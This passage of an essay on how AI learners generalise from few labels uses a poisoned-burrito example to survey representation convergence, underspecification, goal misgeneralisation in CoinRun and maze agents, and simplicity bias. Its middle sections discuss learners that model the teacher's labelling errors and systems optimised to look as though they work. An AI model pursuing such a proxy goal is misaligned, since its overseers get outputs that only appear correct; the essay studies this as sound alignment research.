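This correction may go too far. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that for one family of language models, LLaMA-1, it changed a correlation from 0.68 to −0.85, and they traced the change to taking the best match over all layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, the upward trend in CKA remained. They regard convergence on the overall structure as an open question. However, a high CKA score doesn't have to come from anything the models learned. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, measured higher CKA between untrained language models (0.864) than between trained ones (0.612).

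The agreement on neighbours has held up better, but the burrito case depends on how fine that agreement is. Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap collapses on larger collections if the number of neighbours stays at ten, and concluded that models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to the test itself, since the ten nearest items in a larger collection are closer together and matching neighbours depends on finer differences. Either way, comparing two models on a thousand assorted Wikipedia images mainly tests whether both put a burrito near other food, and is very unlikely to test whether both separate a wholesome burrito from an identical-looking one with ricin in it. Huh and colleagues also note that models can't converge on information their inputs lack, and that a system built for one narrow purpose may do better with a shortcut.

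Comparisons with people also support this view for ordinary concepts. *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (2023) used a vocabulary of 20,000 words and found that larger and better language models organise concepts more like people do. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that the concepts language models form from text alone predict human judgements and resemble patterns of activity in the brain.

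*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the same point using what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If something inside a model responds both to burritos and to poisoned burritos, it might mean "burrito", or "wholesome or poisoned burrito", and similarity scores don't settle which. Two models could share that representation exactly, and this wouldn't show that either has the concept the teacher wants.

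### A few labels for a concept already learned

The argument from pretraining requires less agreement than this. Modern systems first learn to predict large amounts of text or images, then learn a particular task. If the first stage has already produced the concept "burrito that is safe to eat", the teacher's examples only have to select it. Wentworth and Lorell argue that babies must do nearly all the work of finding possible meanings before they hear a new word, because they can learn it from a handful of examples.

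Ten yes-or-no labels can distinguish at most 2^10, or 1,024, possibilities. That is far too few to pick out one rule from every conceivable rule, but it could be enough to pick out one concept from those a model already has. Most of those concepts, such as "car" and "soup", would fail to match the labels for the first few burritos. However, "burrito", "burrito that is safe to eat" and "thing the teacher would call a safe burrito" all fit the ten labels. Pretraining helps a lot by removing the absurd rules, but several sensible ones still fit, and experiments are needed to find out which one the network learns.

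Wentworth recognised that any process for collecting labels is at best a proxy for what people want, and that a learner can always fit the labels by modelling the process. He was writing about human values as a whole, but noted that the argument applies to training for any task. He hoped that a pretrained model would have a simple representation of what people actually value, so that a second learner could score well just by reusing it. The system would then be using those values as "a proxy for our proxy".

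A capable learner will find the intended concept only if the mistakes in its labels are hard to predict. Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 burritos and gets 50 wrong. A learner that uses its own concept of a safe burrito matches 950 of the labels. If the 50 mistakes are random, a learner that models the teacher can't predict them and does no better. If they occur because the teacher always approves burritos with a certain odourless mould, a learner that models the teacher can match all 1,000 labels, and training will favour it. Wentworth therefore describes a window in which the labels are good enough to pick out the human concept but too noisy for the learner to work out how people produced them, though he said this window might not exist. A more capable learner will also find patterns in mistakes that look random to a weaker one, so in this respect greater capability makes the outcome worse.

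He gave a 70% chance that systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values and, if they did, a 10 to 20% chance that training would aim a system at it. Multiplying these gives 7 to 14%, in line with his overall estimate of about 10%. So one of the best-known defenders of natural concepts was fairly confident that a model would have the right concept, but thought ordinary training was unlikely to select it. He expected the most likely failure to be a system optimised to look as though it was working.

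Christiano has a similar worry. He calls predicting how a human would answer "also a natural thing" for a system to learn, especially if its work already requires it to predict people. If natural concepts are the ones useful for prediction, then the labeller's opinion is a very natural concept, and arguments that the intended rule is natural also apply to the rule of predicting the labeller's opinion.

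### Working out what the teacher meant

People shown the tank photographs would see at once that someone might mean tanks, sunshine or brightness, and most would guess tanks, based on what they know about why someone would show them such pictures. Arbital's page on ambiguous inductions lists "Gricean implication" as a possible approach but doesn't develop the idea. The philosopher Paul Grice studied how listeners infer more than a speaker's words literally mean by assuming that the speaker chose those words for a reason.

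A system that predicts people well could do the same. Suppose that 99 in 100 people who show a machine some burritos and ask for another want one they can eat. The ten labels fit "burrito" and "burrito that is safe to eat" equally well, so, as with the huskies on snow, they don't change the starting odds, which here are 99 to one in favour of the safe one. But these starting odds come from knowledge of people. Christiano's "learning the prior" was meant to supply such knowledge through an elaborate procedure, and the optimist claims that reading most of what people have written supplies much of it anyway. That reading would also deal with ricin and iodine-131, because a system that has read toxicology doesn't need a labelled example of each poison to predict that the teacher would object.

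This is the optimists' best argument, because it explains how a learner could be right about cases the examples didn't cover. It requires the system to follow what the teacher meant, which can differ from what the teacher would say. For example, if the burrito contained a poison that no test could detect, the teacher would say yes to it despite not wanting a poisoned burrito.

The commenter on Arbital who thought a system could predict the user's answer concluded that the open question "seems to be about motivation rather than inductive capability". Yudkowsky replied that the system would still have to learn what a "user" is, which makes the proposal circular. For the system to act on its prediction, the designers have to give it a goal such as "do what the user means", which it has to learn through training. If the user was always the person at the keyboard during training, then "the user"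 and "whoever is at the keyboard" fit every example equally well. Predicting what the user meant can't show which concept was intended, because the prediction already depends on who counts as the user. The commenter's remedy was to build up from easier inferences to harder ones. Pretraining makes this more plausible, since a model of human text will probably have learned the concept of a user before anyone trains it to serve one, but training still has to select that concept over its rivals.

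### Having a concept and aiming at it

All three arguments are mainly about what concepts a system has learned. A system can learn exactly what "safe to eat" means and still pursue a different goal, just as a poisoner can have the same concept of poison as a doctor.

Usama and Chang offer weak experimental evidence that networks can hold information without using it. They gave 16 language models 800 reasoning problems and trained a simple classifier on one model's internal activity to predict whether that model would answer correctly. On other models, the classifier was right 66% of the time, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time. When they removed the part of the activity that the classifier relied on, only 1.5 to 5.5% of answers changed. They concluded that the models share information about correctness but hardly use it. However, the classifier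 had found very little, so removing what it relied on could hardly have changed many answers.

Wentworth and Yudkowsky came close to agreeing on this distinction in 2024. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guessed that they differed mainly because Yudkowsky rejected natural abstraction and expected AI systems to think in concepts alien to people. Wentworth gave that view a 10 to 20% chance of being basically right, and said a 99% chance of doom would be reasonable if it was.

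Yudkowsky's reply in the comments was more qualified. He expected an AI system to share some human concepts for predicting the natural world, such as electrons. He expected less overlap in concepts about actions, and much less in what he called reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. One example is "easy to understand", a category that a system with nothing like human effort might lack. He also counted human values as reflective concepts. One commenter objected that people could learn to predict what an intelligent alien species found easy to understand without sharing its mind, and an AI system could presumably do the same with people.

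On this division, "safe to eat" looks like one of the easier concepts because it depends on human bodies, which are part of the world the system has to predict, and not on how the system itself works. "Appetising" would be harder. Someone who expects a capable learner to find the intended concept in the burrito case can therefore accept most of Yudkowsky's doubts about shared concepts.

Yudkowsky also doubted that machine learning could reliably point a system in any direction its builders chose, even if the system had a good enough version of the concept. He guessed that this doubt accounted for more of the disagreement. Wentworth answered that they probably didn't disagree about this, because he didn't expect training to do that either. He had more hope for techniques such as "retargeting the search", in which people would redirect a search process inside the system instead of relying on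 training to aim it.

If a concept has a simple form inside a network, researchers might be able to find it and use it directly. Another commenter thought that a system which predicts people would represent their values fairly explicitly, and that good tools for reading networks could extract them, though he saw no reason for the system to share those values by default. Wentworth had suggested something similar in 2020, but cautioned that nobody knew what kind of object to look for, so researchers might not recognise the right concept even if they found it.

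## What happens along dimensions the examples never varied

A network still has to learn from the teacher's examples, whatever it learned in pretraining. If the learner is simple enough, we can calculate exactly what it learns from them about a property that was the same in every example.

### A classifier with two inputs

Suppose a classifier receives two numbers for each item: filling, which is 1 if the item has a burrito filling and 0 if it doesn't, and toxin, the amount of botulinum toxin in it. The classifier computes

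score = w_f × filling + w_t × toxin + b

and converts the score into p, the probability that the item is a burrito that is safe to eat, using p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)). A score of 3 gives 95%, 0 gives 50% and −3 gives 5%. Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts with some value for each weight and repeatedly adjusts it a little to reduce the errors. Each adjustment to the toxin weight is

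change in w_t = −η × Σ (p − y) × toxin

where η sets the size of the step, y is the teacher's label (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the sum runs over the training examples. Toxin is 0 in all ten examples, so every term in the sum is 0. The weight stays where it started, however long the training lasts and however many more toxin-free burritos the teacher adds.

Suppose training ends with w_f = 6 and b = −3, so that burritos score 3 and the other items −3. If the toxin weight started at zero, a poisoned burrito also scores 3, and the classifier gives it a 95% probability of being safe. If the designers drew the starting weight at random, a burrito with 10 units of toxin could score −2 (a 12% probability of being safe) with a weight of −0.5, or 8 (99.97%) with a weight of +0.5. With weights drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the classifier would reject this burrito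 about 38% of the time. Tests on toxin-free items could not show which classifiers would reject it.

A larger dose makes either answer more extreme. Deep networks can behave similarly. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes an earlier proof that networks built from ReLU units make arbitrarily confident predictions far from their training data.

*High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) calls the directions that training never changes a "frozen subspace", and counts them as an advantage because a large network can't overfit in directions it never learns. *Minnorm training* (2018) proposes a training method that shrinks the random starting values in these directions to zero, because they otherwise persist and make predictions worse. For the burrito classifier, this would make every trained classifier ignore poison, instead of leaving its response to poison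 to chance.

A frozen weight also keeps any useful value it already had. If pretraining on text about food poisoning had left the toxin weight at −6, training on ten toxin-free burritos would not change it, and the classifier would still reject poison. This is the simplest form of the optimists' argument from pretraining. The argument is weaker for a deep network, where the weights on the toxin input still don't change, but those in later layers do, and they can change what the network does with that input.

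The order of training can matter too, because each stage sets the starting point for the next. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on one goal and then another. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more, and they valued the second goal's other feature much less than when the goals shared nothing.

If a property is constant at some value other than zero, training changes its weight even though the examples don't show whether the property matters. Suppose the second input is temperature instead of toxin, and all ten items were at 20°C. The same errors adjust both the temperature weight and b, but each step in the temperature weight is 20 times as large. The examples determine only the total, b + 20 × w_temp, which has to be −3. Starting from zero, training reaches this total with a temperature weight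 of about −0.15 and b close to 0. A burrito at 60°C then scores about 6 − 9 = −3, so the classifier rejects hot burritos as firmly as things that aren't burritos. Engineers often subtract each input's average before training, which turns the constant 20 into 0 and leaves the weight at its starting value.

### One poison at a time

Now suppose the classifier has separate inputs for botulinum and ricin, both with weights that start at zero, and the teacher adds a burrito with one unit of botulinum, labelled "no". The classifier gives it a 95% chance of being safe, so the error is large and training lowers the botulinum weight. If the filling weight and b stay fixed, the poisoned burrito scores −3 once the botulinum weight reaches −6. The ricin input is still 0 in all eleven examples, so its weight stays at zero and a burrito with ricin still scores 3. A ricin example would correct the ricin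 weight but leave the iodine-131 weight unchanged. Yudkowsky's series of poisons on Arbital therefore describes this learner accurately.

A shared feature can help. Suppose the classifier has another input, "poisonous", which is 1 for any poisoned burrito, and the teacher gives one negative example for each of k poisons. Each example changes both the weight for its own poison and the shared weight, so the shared weight changes k times as much as each of the others. The two weights for each poisoned burrito must add up to −6, so the shared weight ends at −6k/(k + 1).

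| Poisons in the negative examples | Weight on "poisonous" | Score with a new poison | Probability of "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 95% |
| 1 | −3 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | −4 | −1 | 27% |
| 5 | −5 | −2 | 12% |
| 20 | −5.7 | −2.7 | 6% |

Examples of a few poisons can therefore protect against others, a better result than Yudkowsky's series suggests. But the learner needs a feature that responds to the new poison as well as to the old ones, and at least one poisoned example to connect that feature to the label. The first row shows that without such an example, the learner isn't protected even if pretraining has given it an excellent concept of poison.

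### Many models with the same score

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, give the general form of the problem for functions whose inputs are all +1 or −1. Suppose that input x_i is +1 in every training example and that the function f fits them all. Then

f(x) + (1 − x_i) × Δ(x)

also fits them all, for any function Δ, because 1 − x_i is 0 throughout training. Once x_i is −1, that factor becomes 2, and Δ can change the answer to anything.

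The examples can also leave out a combination of properties even when each property varies on its own. Abbe and colleagues describe a network that learns to predict a majority vote among three voters from training data in which voters 1 and 2 never both vote no. Their theory, which they prove for some simple networks and support with experiments on Transformers, predicts that the network will learn (x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2, where +1 is yes and −1 is no. This function gives the right result for all six combinations in the training data. But when voters 1 and 2 vote no and voter 3 votes yes, it gives +1, even though the majority voted no.

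A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues looked for underspecification in working systems in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, and tested them on ordinary and distorted photographs. They did the same with 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, all starting from the same pretrained network.

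| Test images | ResNet-50: average accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: average accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

The copies of ResNet-50 scored nearly the same on ordinary photographs, but their scores varied about 24 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on distorted ones. The larger pretrained model was much more accurate on every test, which supports the optimists. Its copies also varied less than ResNet-50's on pixelated images, but they varied more when the contrast changed, so scale and pretraining had not removed the problem.

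D'Amour and colleagues found a similar result with medical images. They trained ten copies of a system to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina taken with four types of camera, then compared two of the copies closely. The two copies' probabilities were about equally reliable for those four types, but clearly differed in reliability for a fifth type that wasn't used in training.

They also used a standard epidemic model, in which β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 days. The standard formula for the peak gives 30% of the population infected at once in the first case and about 5% in the second. The pair that gradient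 descent reaches depends on the starting value of D, much as the toxin weight depends on its own starting value.

Comparing seeds can reveal a gap in the examples, but agreement between seeds doesn't rule one out. If the designers start the toxin weight at zero every time, all 50 classifiers will agree that the poisoned burrito is safe. *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, 2019) describes a measure that needs only one trained model. It finds the directions in which the weights can change with almost no effect on the training error, then calculates how much those changes would alter the prediction for a new case. In the burrito classifier, the only such direction is the toxin weight, and raising it by 1 raises the score by the amount of toxin. The measure is therefore 0 for every toxin-free item and 10 for a burrito with 10 units of toxin, even if the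 weight started at zero. On four ordinary datasets, its correlation with the disagreement among 20 separately trained networks ranged from 0.50 to 0.87. A high value would be a good reason for the system to abstain or ask, but the measure can't detect a toxin that isn't among the model's inputs.

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, proposed a formal measure for a whole task, the degree of underspecification:

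vol(H′) / vol(H)

Teney and colleagues consider the largest set of models from a chosen architecture in which every model has low error on the training and validation data, but any two disagree on almost every out-of-distribution case. Taken literally, the last condition is too strict for yes-or-no labels, because two of any three models must agree on each case. In practice, they train several models at once, penalise them for responding to the same features, and treat the number they can train this way as a sign of how underspecified the task is. To keep the features meaningful, they restrict the models to the kinds of variation found in a broad collection of unlabelled images. If the property that matters doesn't vary in that collection, the method will probably miss it too.

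Later research takes underspecification as established and works out its consequences. According to *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), earlier researchers estimated that 86% of papers on medical image classification ran more than a 5% risk of falsely claiming that one model beat another. That estimate left out differences between random seeds, and including them raises the amount of evidence a paper needs to claim that one model is better. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) studies models of prostate cancer risk whose predictions don't rise or fall steadily with a measurement as they should, and uses clinicians' experience to correct them. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) treats underspecification as a problem for AI alignment, because models with equally low training error may solve a task in qualitatively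 different ways.

### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can stay competent in a new situation but pursue a goal other than the one it was trained for, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the hazards but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

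In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up that repeated the experiment, the agent trained on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the far end. When the coin was moved, the agent got it in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. An agent running to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, and the small difference between the two agents may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

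Unlike the toxin, the coin appeared in every level, so training did adjust the weights that respond to it. But running to the end earned exactly the same reward as going to the coin, so the reward could not favour either goal, and which one the agent learned depended on its own biases. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general proof that training an agent in an environment that is ambiguous between goals can lead to goal misgeneralisation, but does not show how often this happens.

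Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The problem was harder to fix in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. After training with the cheese always in the top right corner, the agent went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese randomly within a region around the corner, the agent stopped relying on location only if the region was quite large.

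### How much varied training helps

These results suggest training on more varied cases, and some theory supports this. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that ReLU networks can learn a linear rule well enough to apply it far outside their training data, if there are enough training examples and they cover all directions. In its experiments, errors were much larger when the examples covered only some directions. The paper also shows that these networks can't extrapolate most nonlinear rules.

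A few varied cases may not be enough. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes, and finding it is worth 1 point. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 points per maze on average. If training stops once the agent is within 0.02 points of the best possible average, it may well stop with this agent. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove a general version of this and propose minimax-regret training instead, in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). An agent's regret in a maze is the best reward anyone could get there minus the reward the agent gets. An adversary chooses mazes where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to reduce it. If the agent always goes to the corner, the adversary can choose mazes that all have the cheese elsewhere, which raises the average loss from 0.01 points to nearly 1.

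They also prove that an agent within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret will be within ε of the best possible reward on any mixture of the available mazes. This guarantee assumes that training gets that close and that the adversary finds the worst cases. The experiments tested what happens when practical methods only approximate these conditions.

With ordinary random sampling, the agent learned to go to the cheese only if the cheese was away from the corner in about 10% of training mazes. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%, and some with less. In a second task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, even random sampling worked with 1%. The most advanced method used an adversary that could edit mazes and a program that calculated the best possible reward exactly. It remained robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share of such examples the researchers tried, down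 to 1 in 100,000. Designers won't usually have such a program. When the same adversary had to estimate the best reward from the agent's past scores, the method did worse than random sampling on the third task, which involved collecting keys to open chests.

Variety can also change how a network solves a problem. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks on patterns of arbitrary words. The network saw one example of an ABA or ABB pattern, then two new words, and had to supply the third. It could learn the abstract pattern or rely on statistics about particular words. To find out which, Li and Webb replaced the internal activity marking one pattern with that marking the other, and counted how often the network's answer switched to match. The answer switched 0% of the time in networks trained with 50 words, 5% with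 100, and close to 100% with 500 or more. With 100 words, increasing the number of patterns from two to ten raised the figure from 5% to 95%. Networks trained on few words also eventually developed the abstract mechanism if training continued long after they had become accurate.

In another experiment, Li and Webb trained some networks with each word in only one role, always as A or always as B. All of these networks did well on ordinary tests. When tested with the roles reversed, those trained on 100 words failed, but those trained on a larger vocabulary still did well. The larger-vocabulary result is good evidence for the optimists, because no word had changed roles during training.

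CoinRun's 100,000 levels had no such effect. This is probably because a larger vocabulary makes it harder to memorise each word's usual role but no harder to learn the pattern, whereas "run to the right" is as easy to learn from 100,000 levels as from ten. The burrito problem is more like CoinRun, because a rule that ignores poison stays just as simple if the teacher adds a million unpoisoned burritos with different fillings, wrappings and plates.

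To teach the learner about poison from labels, someone has to include examples that vary in whether the food is poisoned. An adversary can search for such examples, but only among the cases it can produce. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues left out every maze that could separate the two goals, the adversary could supply one only if its edits could create it. They also assume that the reward is correct in these rare cases. A kitchen simulator that doesn't model toxins will never produce a poisoned burrito. Even if it does model them, someone still has to make sure that each poisoned burrito gets the right label.

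## Which explanation a learner prefers when several fit

Examples can mislead a learner even about a property that varies, if it always varies together with another one. Suppose all five of the teacher's burritos came in foil and none of the other five items did. "Has a burrito filling" and "comes in foil" then give the same answer for all ten items, much as reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward in CoinRun. Training can change the classifier's response to both properties, unlike its response to toxin, which stayed at its starting value. How the classifier treats soup in a foil tub, or a burrito on a plate, depends on which rule it prefers.

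### Simplicity in bits

Simplicity bias is a learner's tendency to settle on the simplest rule that fits. To make "simplest" exact, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, use a description language that gives each rule f a length ℓ(f) in bits, subject to

Σ 2^(−ℓ(f)) ≤ 1

Under this condition, at most 1,024 rules can have descriptions of ten bits or fewer. The condition also lets 2^(−ℓ(f)) serve as the prior probability of a rule f with description length ℓ(f). If the foil rule takes 5 bits and the filling rule 12, the foil rule is 2^7, or 128, times as probable before training. Both rules fit all ten labels, so training doesn't change these odds, as with the huskies on snow.

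The bias is useful when new cases resemble old ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, a learner that picks the shortest fitting rule has an error rate of at most

(ℓ(f*) × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

on new cases from the same source as its n examples, where f* is the intended rule. For a 100-bit rule and 10,000 examples, the limit is about 0.7% at 95% confidence. But the foil rule meets this guarantee as easily as the filling rule does, because every burrito from that source comes in foil. Yang and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that fits the training data and is shorter than the intended one. The foil rule is a shortcut in this sense, and a learner that picks the shortest fitting rule will never prefer the filling rule to it.

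More data can help if the shortcut sometimes fails. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe an idealised learner that chooses the rule p with the lowest value of

L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the length of the rule, N is the number of examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits it takes to record each label because the rule predicts it imperfectly. Suppose a few burritos come unwrapped, which costs the foil rule 0.01 extra bits per example. The filling rule is 7 bits longer but costs nothing extra, so the foil rule is cheaper up to 700 examples and the filling rule is cheaper after that. If every burrito comes in foil, neither rule has any extra cost, and the foil rule stays cheaper however many examples the teacher adds.

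More data can also make a learner generalise worse. Suppose each shop prints its own patterns on its paper bags, and the patterns help to predict which items are burritos. Memorising all the patterns takes a long rule, so the learner avoids it while data are scarce. With enough examples, the rule's better predictions outweigh its length, and the learner adopts it even though it fails at the next shop. Marty and colleagues tested both effects by having networks sort images of handwritten digits into low and high numbers. The digit's colour was a simple but unreliable clue, and a watermark was a more predictive one that took a lot of memorising. As the amount of data grew, the networks switched clues in the way the theory predicted.

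### Green and grue

A puzzle devised by the philosopher Nelson Goodman shows how much description length depends on the language used. Suppose that every emerald examined before some time t is green. Goodman defined the word "grue" to apply to things examined before t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before t is therefore both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well but predict different colours for the first emerald examined after t.

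Whether "green" or "grue" is simpler depends on which words a language treats as basic. "Green" seems simpler in English because the definition of "grue" mentions a time. In a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", where bleen things are blue if examined before t and green otherwise, a green thing would be defined as one that is grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. The definition of "green" would then mention a time. Poole and Mackworth's recoded features have the same effect on decision trees as this change of basic words. Similarly, a neural network's inputs, architecture and earlier training affect which rules are simple for it. Marty and colleagues note that the length of a rule depends on the learner, because a learning algorithm can have any amount of knowledge about the task built into it.

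The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* gives an argument for "green" that doesn't depend on vocabulary. One method keeps predicting that all emeralds are green until a blue one turns up, then switches to the version of "grue" that fits. A second method always predicts that the emeralds will be blue from the next one on. If all emeralds are green, the first method is right from the start, and if they turn blue at some point, it makes one mistake and is right afterwards. The second method never arrives at "all emeralds are green", even if that is true. People can agree that the first method is better whether their language uses "green" or "grue".

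The argument assumes that "green" and the various versions of "grue" are the only possibilities. It also concerns only the long run, so it equally allows a method that expects blue after the third emerald and switches to "green" when the colour doesn't change. The first method corrects itself only after someone sees a blue emerald, which in the burrito problem might mean after somebody has eaten the poisoned burrito.

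### Why the larger feature gets most of the credit

For a simple classifier, we can calculate how it divides its reliance between two features that always agree. Suppose it receives a number for foil, which is +3 for items in foil and −3 for the rest, and a number for filling, which is +1 or −1. Foil might have the larger number because it covers more of the photograph. The classifier computes

score = w_foil × foil + w_filling × filling

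and has to give every burrito a score of at least 1 and everything else a score of −1 or less. Many pairs of weights do this. A common measure of simplicity for networks is the size of the weights, here the sum of their squares.

| Weight on foil | Weight on filling | Foil's share of the score | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 1/6 | 1/2 | 50% | 0.278 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 100% | 0.111 |
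| 0.3 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.100 |

The last row is the smallest possible solution. Foil contributes 90% of the score although it is only three times as large as the other feature, because a larger feature gets a larger weight, which then multiplies a larger number. For features of size a and b, the first contributes a²/(a² + b²) of the score. The classifier therefore accepts soup in a foil tub, which scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and rejects a burrito on a plate, which scores −0.8.

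Gradient descent reaches the same ratio even when training does not explicitly favour small weights. If both weights start at zero, each step changes the foil weight three times as much as the filling weight. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) cites proofs that training with the standard loss for classifiers finds a maximum-margin model when one exists. Such a model separates the two classes as widely as possible for a given size of weights. For a linear classifier, this is the smallest-weight solution up to an overall scale. The paper also cites Puli and colleagues (2023), who showed that this bias towards a maximum margin can stop a linear model from using the label even when the label is one of its inputs.

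Foil's 90% share of the score depends on the units. If an engineer records filling in a unit ten times smaller, its values become +10 and −10, and its share rises to 100/109, or 92%. The food is the same, but the classifier now rejects the soup and accepts the burrito on the plate. The choice of units affects this learner much as the choice between "green" and "grue" affects one that counts words. Several small features can also outweigh a large one. If ten features of size 1, including filling, all match the label in training, together they get 10/19 of the score and foil gets 9/19.

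Earlier experiments found even stronger preferences in deep networks. Shah and colleagues (2020) joined pairs of images so that a handwritten 0 always came with a photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to give the right answer. The networks they trained relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph didn't change their answers. Larger networks, ensembles and adversarial training made no difference. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, on the same task, the strongest components of what networks have learned generally do respond to the photograph. A network may therefore learn a feature that has no visible effect on its ordinary answers.

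### Simple for the network and simple for the teacher

The digit is simpler than the photograph by almost any standard, including a person's, but other cases are less clear. Researchers don't agree on what makes a feature simple for a network. Paren lists several proposals: a feature is simple if its boundary needs few straight pieces, if it changes slowly across the input, if a network with few parameters can learn it, or if a simple readout can detect it before training. He expects these measures to agree for most natural features. In his own work he follows Hermann and colleagues (2024), who speak of a feature's availability, meaning how easily a network can extract and use it, rather than its simplicity.

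Paren's experiments use a rule that is short to describe but very hard for a network to find. The input is a string of bits, about half of which matter, and the answer depends on whether an odd number of those bits are 1. With 20 bits, a teacher can state the rule by listing the ten positions that matter. There are 184,756 possible lists, so specifying one takes fewer than 18 bits. But learning the rule from examples is provably hard for a broad class of methods, partly because knowing only some of the positions doesn't help predict the answer. If a longer string followed the same kind of rule and a cruder clue gave the same answers in training, we could expect a network to learn the cruder clue.

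Which features are easy to learn can also depend on the kind of network. Paren compared Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, with multilayer perceptrons, a simpler kind of network. The Transformers handled noisy labels better but had trouble learning complex features, even when those features were perfectly reliable and there was plenty of data. Noise affected the perceptrons more, but they improved steadily on complex features as the data grew. Architecture may not explain all of these differences, because the Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting and the two kinds of network were trained with different settings.

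Yang and colleagues give an example where few teachers would think of the learner's simplest rule. The teacher has in mind strings of one or more zeros followed by the same number of ones, and labels every string of up to four digits, of which only 01 and 0011 are positive. Listing those two strings can take fewer bits than describing how to count and compare, so the learner may adopt the list and reject 000111. A person would probably find the general rule simpler, because people already know how to count.

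### Maze agents that prefer crosses

The most systematic measurement of such preferences is in Jason Ross Brown and Edward James Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach an object in a small maze. The object was one of 12 combinations of three colours and four shapes, such as a red cross, and stayed the same throughout a stage of training. Twelve agents had one stage, and 96 had a second, sometimes with the same object. Because the object's colour and shape always appeared together within a stage, the agents could not tell from the reward whether a red cross was valuable for being red or for being a cross.

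Brown and Young then put each of the 108 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used every pair from 24 objects, including some with a colour and shapes that no agent had trained on, which gave 276 test environments with 100 runs in each.

These 108 agents had trained only in mazes with one object, so their choices between two could have been erratic. To test this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and assumed that the chance of the agent choosing A over B depended only on the difference between their scores. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the predictions were right about which object was more popular 89.73% of the time. That average covers the 108 agents and 190 more from a later part of the study that introduced distracting objects during training.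 The agents' preferences were fairly coherent, so a designer who tests some of an agent's choices can predict many of the others.

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, and crosses had the strongest influence. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black had the weakest influence, perhaps because the maze walls were black too.

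Brown and Young predict these preferences with a method they call latent policy gradients, which treats an object's value as the sum of values for its colour and its shape. Each feature has a fixed strength, and training on a goal raises the values of its features in proportion to their strengths until the goal as a whole is valuable enough. The fitted strengths were 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. Leaving aside smaller effects, a red cross should therefore get 8.9/13.4, or 66%, of its value from its shape, and a red diamond only 44%. This matches the order of the agents' preferences. The foil calculation has the same form, with strengths of 9 and 1.

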